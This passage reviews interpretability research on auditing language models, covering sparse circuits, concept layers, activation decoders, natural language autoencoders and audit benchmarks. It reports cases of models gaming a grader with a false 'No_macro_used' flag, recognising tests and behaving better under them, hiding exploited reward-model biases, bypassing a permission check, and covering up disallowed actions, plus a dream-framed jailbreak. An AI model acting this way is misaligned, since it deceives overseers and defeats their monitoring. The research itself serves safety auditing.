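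The protection covers only what the developer chose. On the next 64 words in the ranking, which had no heads, the RECAP model did no better than the ordinary one (0.66 against 0.70). This is a serious limit for auditors, because a head also needs correct answers to train on. A program can supply those answers when the question is whether a word is in a text, but nobody has a list of the moments when a model was planning to deceive someone.

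Later training can also undo the effect. When Dingeto removed the heads and continued training, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of it. Even then, a readable fact may play little part in the model's behaviour, since swapping the stored content barely changed it.

### One weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a method that doesn't need a list of facts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

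The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

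A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making a model sparser without changing its size made it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and prediction. But the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way.

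Most of the surviving weights still have no simple explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write a rule for when each weight matters. They then switched the weight off everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else repaired no more than 25%.

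| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on short stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, ordinary | 12% | 0.4% |

On the stories, the sparse model's advantage grew from less than twofold to more than sixfold under the stricter test. This test is hard to pass because one short rule has to cover all the text on which a weight matters. Some weights also have effects too small to measure properly. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

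### Concepts built into the model

Guide Labs applied interpretability during training at a much larger scale with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The model's final activation must pass through a layer made up of these known concepts, about three times as many unknown concepts that the model learns without labels, and a remainder.

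The contributions simply add up, so the score for each possible token splits exactly:

$$\text{score} = \text{known concepts} + \text{unknown concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each token.

Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, scored between 48.2 and 67.3, and Steerling was about 11% below their average. After training to follow instructions, it scored 33.6 on a different set of tests, about 26% below the average of five other instruction-trained models. All of these models are well behind the best of 2026. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance.

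Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that it doesn't reduce performance more as models grow. But the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling. The researchers acknowledge that this put the smallest models at a disadvantage. It probably also made the improvement with scale look steeper.

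By their measure, concepts account for 88% of Steerling's output scores before instruction training. This figure includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't mean people can name the reasons for 88% of an output. The labels on known concepts can also be incomplete. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might carry information about gender as well. Its calculated contribution would still be correct, but a reader wouldn't know from the label that gender may have contributed to the output.

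Madsen and colleagues describe their guarantee as targeted, and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers below the concepts are still an ordinary transformer, so a reader can learn that a concept made a word more likely, but not how the model arrived at the concept. As with RECAP, the named concepts cover only what people chose before training. If the model developed a harmful goal that nobody had named, that goal could affect the model's output through the unknown concepts or the remainder.

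### Explaining less of the model

An explanation can also be short because it has a narrower scope. Steerling's explanation of one token uses at most 160 of the model's more than 130,000 concepts, and each of OpenAI's circuits covers one task. The complexity gap theorem still applies, but to a much simpler function than the whole model.

Another of OpenAI's circuits shows the risk. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. On the test examples, "it counts how deeply the list is nested" would describe the model's behaviour well, even though the circuit doesn't work that way.

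Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and a nested list has two opening brackets. After 10 tokens the average is 0.2, and the model gets the answer right. After 100 tokens it is 0.02, and the model treats the list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, then found it in both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the model add a second bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

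The short description works only on lists like those in the test. The circuit also predicts what happens on longer lists, but interpreting a circuit took a researcher roughly a day. Even this explanation has a limited range, because the six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network and may do other jobs when the model reads other text.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to stand in for a frontier model on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. "Bridges" would translate between the two models' activations at every layer. In an early test on two four-layer models, one sparse and one ordinary, they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to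 close the string with a single mark. A second test had a weaker effect.

The right range is much harder to define for deception than for quotation marks. Researchers would have to collect examples of deception and train the stand-in to match the frontier model on them. If the frontier model later deceived someone in an unfamiliar way, the stand-in's explanation might no longer apply, and the reader couldn't tell this from the explanation. Comparing the two models' outputs on each new input would catch some of these cases, but not those in which both models gave the same answer for different reasons.

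### An assistant that reads the map

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt, who also worked on LatentQA, proposes training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour off. Researchers would train the assistant on many examples, then find a way for people to extract what it had learned. The assistant might come to understand the model far better than any person does, while people would read only its answers to their questions.

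*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version built for Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder converts each activation into at most 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with extra trained weights, receives only those concepts and a question. The reader can inspect the same short list that the decoder used, whereas an activation oracle receives the whole activation, which makes it hard to tell which part led to an answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer.

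Most of the training used ordinary web text. The encoder took Llama's activations for 16 tokens as input, and the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its users.

Researchers gave Llama a question about a large prime number along with a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. In another test, the researchers tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting the request as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful request 50% of the time, while LatentQA and asking Llama directly each did so less than 30% of the time.

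Limiting the decoder to a short list of 16 concepts can hurt its performance. On a more complicated trick, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, and the best results on the secret hints also came without the limit. More training helped the decoder, but the interpretability of the concepts began to level off after about 100 million tokens.

### Checking the assistant's answers

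People who use an assistant need to understand its answers but not the map itself. The answers need a separate accuracy check, because an assistant that predicts a model's behaviour well can still give a false reason for it.

Huang, Choi and colleagues tried to check two surprising answers against the list of concepts. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request. But when they asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of cases. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts".

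The researchers treat this as independent evidence, but it seems weak. The label also covers "tokens like '.'", so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too. For comparison, it would be useful to know how often it appears on requests that have nothing to do with liability.

The other answer has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and times and dates appeared as a factor in about 30% of the decoder's answers about this mistake. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had also found that suppressing neurons for dates corrected the mistake, and this causal experiment is much stronger evidence than the match between the decoder's answers and the concept labels.

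The decoder may also use a concept in a way that its label doesn't suggest, because the encoder and decoder were trained together. In one example where Llama assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader could guess that connection, but others might be as hard to guess as the private codes in Dingeto's NLAs.

Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for answers that help people understand the model, possibly with another language model standing in for them. If the reward depended on how helpful an answer seemed, it could favour plausible answers over accurate ones. Asking the assistant for claims that people can test, which Steinhardt also suggests, is safer. For example, an assistant that attributes an arithmetic mistake to the model's date neurons could predict what will happen when researchers suppress them.

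### Explanations that people need not read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) goes further and looks for explanations that a program can use, whether or not a person can understand them. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that once researchers have a formal definition of an explanation, finding one becomes a well-defined search problem. ARC considers finding such explanations a fairly modest goal, and thinks that failing to reach it would be a bad sign for interpretability in general.

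For example, a model might predict that a smiling face will appear on camera because it predicts that a person will stand in front of the camera, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. The prediction about the image is the same in both cases, so the explanation has to be specific enough for a program to tell them apart.

In the plan Winer describes, the program that estimates how often a model would fail catastrophically would also flag signs of deception. Developers could then train the model to avoid whatever caused the flags, but this could also teach it to deceive without triggering them. The plan therefore requires an estimate that remains reliable under such training, as well as a mathematical definition of good behaviour. Developers would read only a probability or a warning, but would have to trust that definition and the program's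 explanation.

ARC's published results are still far from this goal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average loss without running it on any inputs. For example, suppose a single neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and its inputs follow a standard bell curve. A short calculation shows that its average output is 0.399, whereas estimating this to within about 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 random inputs.

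The method beats random sampling on wide networks, but only on those with random weights. These networks have not learned anything, so they contain no plans or concepts to explain. Trained networks have structure that the program would first have to discover. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the institute's returning executive director, calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem that would remain even if the search worked on trained networks. A program with limited capacity has to prioritize what it explains, most obviously by how much each thing affects the model's performance. But a model that behaves well in training while hiding a harmful goal may perform just as well as an honest one. The program would have to explain the hidden goal reliably without spending its capacity on countless other details that don't affect performance either. In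 a 2026 comment on that post, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that the institute now had much clearer answers to most of these questions, but that they might not reassure the critic.

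## How useful are imperfect maps when people audit models?

Auditors can learn a lot about a model without looking inside it, by reading its conversations, asking it to explain itself, or changing a prompt to see whether the answer changes. A map is useful only if it adds to what they can learn this way. So far, maps have been most useful for suggesting explanations that auditors could then check by other methods. They have been less useful for confirming what caused a behaviour, and they provide little evidence that a model is free of a particular danger.

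### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the word does not seem to have been the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analyzed the conversation with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in text but often gets the details wrong. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

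They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned the right language long before the model wrote anything in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that named languages at random would have named the wrong ones too.

The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was something other than English. The researchers hypothesized that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. A model could learn from such examples to infer the user's "real" language from hints. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

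The training data is the main evidence for the explanation, and the NLA helped by showing the researchers what to look for. They find it hard to think of a question to an activation oracle that would have revealed the same thing, since they would first have had to suspect it. However, someone who only read the conversations might also have guessed that a translation had gone wrong. This example was also selected because it was a success, so it doesn't show how often researchers using an NLA follow a false lead.

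In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. It showed features for "ends with 91" on the original problem, and a stronger influence from the model's own answer than from the tool's.

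With Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA's explanations suggested a motive for something that was already visible. The model had instructions not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Anyone who read the code could see that this was false. The model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the NLA's explanations did, and they described the variable as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* summarises this as the model thinking about how to avoid detection.

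### Does the model know that it is a test?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this problem in Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for "this is a test" by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted that direction from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team did this while understanding very little about how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method.

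Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, without changing the model. On 7 of the 10 evaluations where the NLA's explanations showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the study, reports that the explanations showed suspicion in 26% of transcripts from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

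The 5% threshold came from a rough estimate of the method's false-alarm rate. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary use of Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%. A result of 26% is clearly above that range, but 6% or 7% could be due to false alarms alone.

The researchers can't observe what the model believes, so they changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the measurement changed too.

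- They added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measured suspicion and subtracting it lowered it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from somebody who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

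The AI grader that looked for suspicion in the explanations agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

These checks are good evidence that the measurement responds to how much a situation looks like a test, but weaker evidence that the model itself has concluded that it is one. In the first check, the researchers had put the idea of a test into the activations, so the NLA only had to read it back. In the second, the NLA could have picked up the exam-like wording from an activation and inferred for itself that the prompt was an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA might make its own inferences, but they think it has less scope to do so than a model that reads the whole conversation, because it receives only one activation.

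The measurement also doesn't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did. Testing that requires an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, and even then researchers have to rule out other reasons the intervention might have changed the behaviour.

### A motive that researchers had planted

Audits of models with a planted secret are easier to grade. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it didn't know about the published work that introduced this exercise.

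The agent could always talk to the model. In different runs, it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. These were the main results:

| Data that the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the motive, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved |
| All of the training data | The agent won more often |
| Only the first stage, which included the fictional research | No benefit, because searching worked well alone |

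In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the model had added chocolate, and ran the NLA on the reply. Some NLA explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably raise the win rate in any set-up, and revealed no feature for the idea connecting the habits. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

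Searching the first stage of training data also worked better than searching all of it. When the agent could search every stage, it mostly searched the later ones because it assumed that misbehaviour came from them. With only the first stage available, it would search for something like "reward model" and find the fictional research almost immediately. An auditor who has the right documents may therefore gain more from a text search than from a map.

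The NLA's success without training data is harder to interpret because the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the fictional research before it learned to describe activations. Its explanations may partly reflect that earlier learning, which makes it less clear that it read the motive from the activations. The result is still relevant to real audits, because developers could start an NLA from a suspect model in the same way. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the earlier rules gave too little. That seems reasonable, but it favours the tools that supply such evidence.

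### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help auditors tell if a suspected cause is the real one. The negative result is more persuasive because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three researchers had worked on Anthropic's NLAs.

Their system, CHIVE, collects unexpected behaviours and tests possible causes.

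1. It runs a model 30 times on each of a set of prompts.
2. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

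In one case, a Gemma model wrote faulty code for generating a random number. The investigator suspected that the names of the function's parameters had misled the model. If so, renaming them should prevent the error, and CHIVE can check a prediction like this by making the change. The researchers graded the tools using only the measured results of the edits, and did not treat the investigator's explanations as ground truth.

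In a test of the tools, Claude Opus 4.8 was given a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and had to estimate how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also make five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone. The result was the same for two subject models, three families of predictor models and many settings, including attempts to get the predictor to use the tools better.

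The tools sometimes helped. In the random-number case, the NLA's output indicated that the model expected a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which supported the theory about the parameter names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The outputs usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the transcript already. The outputs almost never indicated whether one had caused the other.

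Each question in CHIVE already contains the suspected cause, so CHIVE does not test whether a tool can suggest one that nobody has thought of. It also covers only causes in the prompt, where a transcript reader can see them, which excludes causes such as the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple. The researchers suggest that tools may work better on sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, but add that failure on simple behaviours is not encouraging for behaviours that are harder to check.

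The result matters for Anthropic's system cards, which describe how its models were tested, often with these tools. A card might report that a model bypassed a permission check but viewed this as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tool added.

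### 720 models with known rules

A tool can also look useful because auditors haven't tried hard enough without it. If asking the model would have revealed its secret, success with a tool doesn't show that auditors needed it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled for this by training models whose explanations of themselves varied in honesty.

The experiment used 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each input had ten fields, and the answer depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight was low, logging was off and a risk estimate was above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, and another third learned to give a false rule that used entirely different fields. The rest were not trained to give reasons.

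GPT-5.1 then received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and tried to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows the share of the model's answers that they predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points:

| Extra information | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
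| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool when those reasons were true. When the reasons were false, or the models had not been trained to give them, gradients and relevance patching raised accuracy by roughly three to five points. Gradients estimate how much a small change in each field would shift the model between yes and no, and relevance patching is a related method. SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

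Zhong and colleagues think this is because gradients track which fields affect the decision, while the other tools mostly detect which fields are in the input and their values. Similarly, in CHIVE, the tools' outputs described the situation but not what caused the behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I}$$

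Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next answer, beyond what the examples, the new input and the model's own explanation provide. If $I$ is zero, the tool cannot help, whatever else it reveals about the model. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. For comparison, learning a yes-or-no answer for certain provides at most 0.69 nats. The limit applies to an ideal predictor, and a real one may fail to use information that it has.

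Even the successful tools did little better than a simple program that used no information from inside the model. The program took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples, and it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Relevance patching was only 0.2 points ahead of it when the models gave false reasons. However, the program was designed for hidden rules that were decision trees, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't have the advantage of knowing the rule's form.

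No method did well on the harder rules. When a rule used four fields and the model hadn't been trained to give reasons, accuracy was 57.2% without a tool and 60.8% with relevance patching, compared with about 50% for guessing. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle with such simple rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits. But a rule that a small model learned in brief extra training may be harder for some tools to find than a motive that affects much of a model's behaviour. Pando also didn't test NLAs or activation oracles, so it is better evidence about SAEs and circuit tracing than about free-text explanations.

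### Leads, confirmation and all-clears

These results conflict less than they seem to, because auditors use maps for different purposes. In the language-switching case, the NLA provided a lead, and the training data confirmed it. In the planted-motive audit, the NLA gave the agent an idea that connected habits the agent could already see. A tool that is often wrong can still be useful in these ways if checking a lead takes much less work than finding one.

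CHIVE and most of Pando's results suggest that the tools are much less useful for confirming a cause. An explanation that mentions both a grader and a false variable fits the theory that the model wrote the variable to fool the grader, but it doesn't show that the model would have left the variable out if it had expected no grader.

Ruling out a danger is even harder. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden motive, and an audit finds it in 40% of those models and never raises a false alarm. An audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden motive only from 10% to 6.25%. Ten such audits would lower it to below 0.1% if each had an independent chance of finding the motive. But if the tool cannot detect a particular motive, for example because it reads the wrong layer, repeating the audit adds no evidence about that motive.

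Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some of its own information into words, which would be another blind spot. A model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) might not be able to describe the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. An NLA starts as a copy of the subject model, so it could have the same limitation.

The same problem affects small claims that something is absent. In the case of the rigged tool, the NLA mentioned deception only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They may be right, but in the blackmail evaluation the NLA missed suspicions that the model was writing down at neighbouring tokens, so the lack of any mention of an earlier plan is weak evidence that there was none. *Whatever the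 Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on the general point. He is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little".

### How two laboratories changed course

Nanda's team had already changed its strategy for similar reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the team said it was disappointed with progress in ambitious reverse engineering, including its own. Existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and many actions in complex environments. Models had also begun to show behaviours such as scheming and test awareness, so researchers could study these directly.

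The argument drew heavily on the team's experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured how accurately they rebuilt activations, but could not tell how useful a given reduction in error was. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were still good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about a person. The team lowered the priority of SAE work but did not dismiss it.

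The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning. More complicated tools have to do better than these. The team warns that the tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements like "I should lie now" could pass every test but miss strategic deception. The team sees ambitious work as one bet among several and does not think it should stop. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees.

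*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this approach selects for methods that beat a simple baseline, at the expense of understanding. It also argues that NLAs fail by either standard, because nobody can trace an explanation to part of an activation and the explanation may be invented. The first objection has some force, since a method may need years of work before it beats a baseline. The second seems too strong, because researchers could look for the faulty training data without having to trace the explanations about Russian to an activation.

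Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Anthropic found a similar problem with its own newest model. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic wants to find the causes of such incidents and explain them publicly.

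Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or on which parts of the context drove its decisions. The tools in CHIVE gave no advantage on a question close to the second of these. The Chinese news site Sina reports in *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026) that Anthropic's team doesn't rely on activations alone, but also changes the context and resamples the model's responses. According to the same article, Anthropic considers activation-based monitoring too unreliable to be a main line of defence, but already useful for catching problems that reading the model's text might miss.
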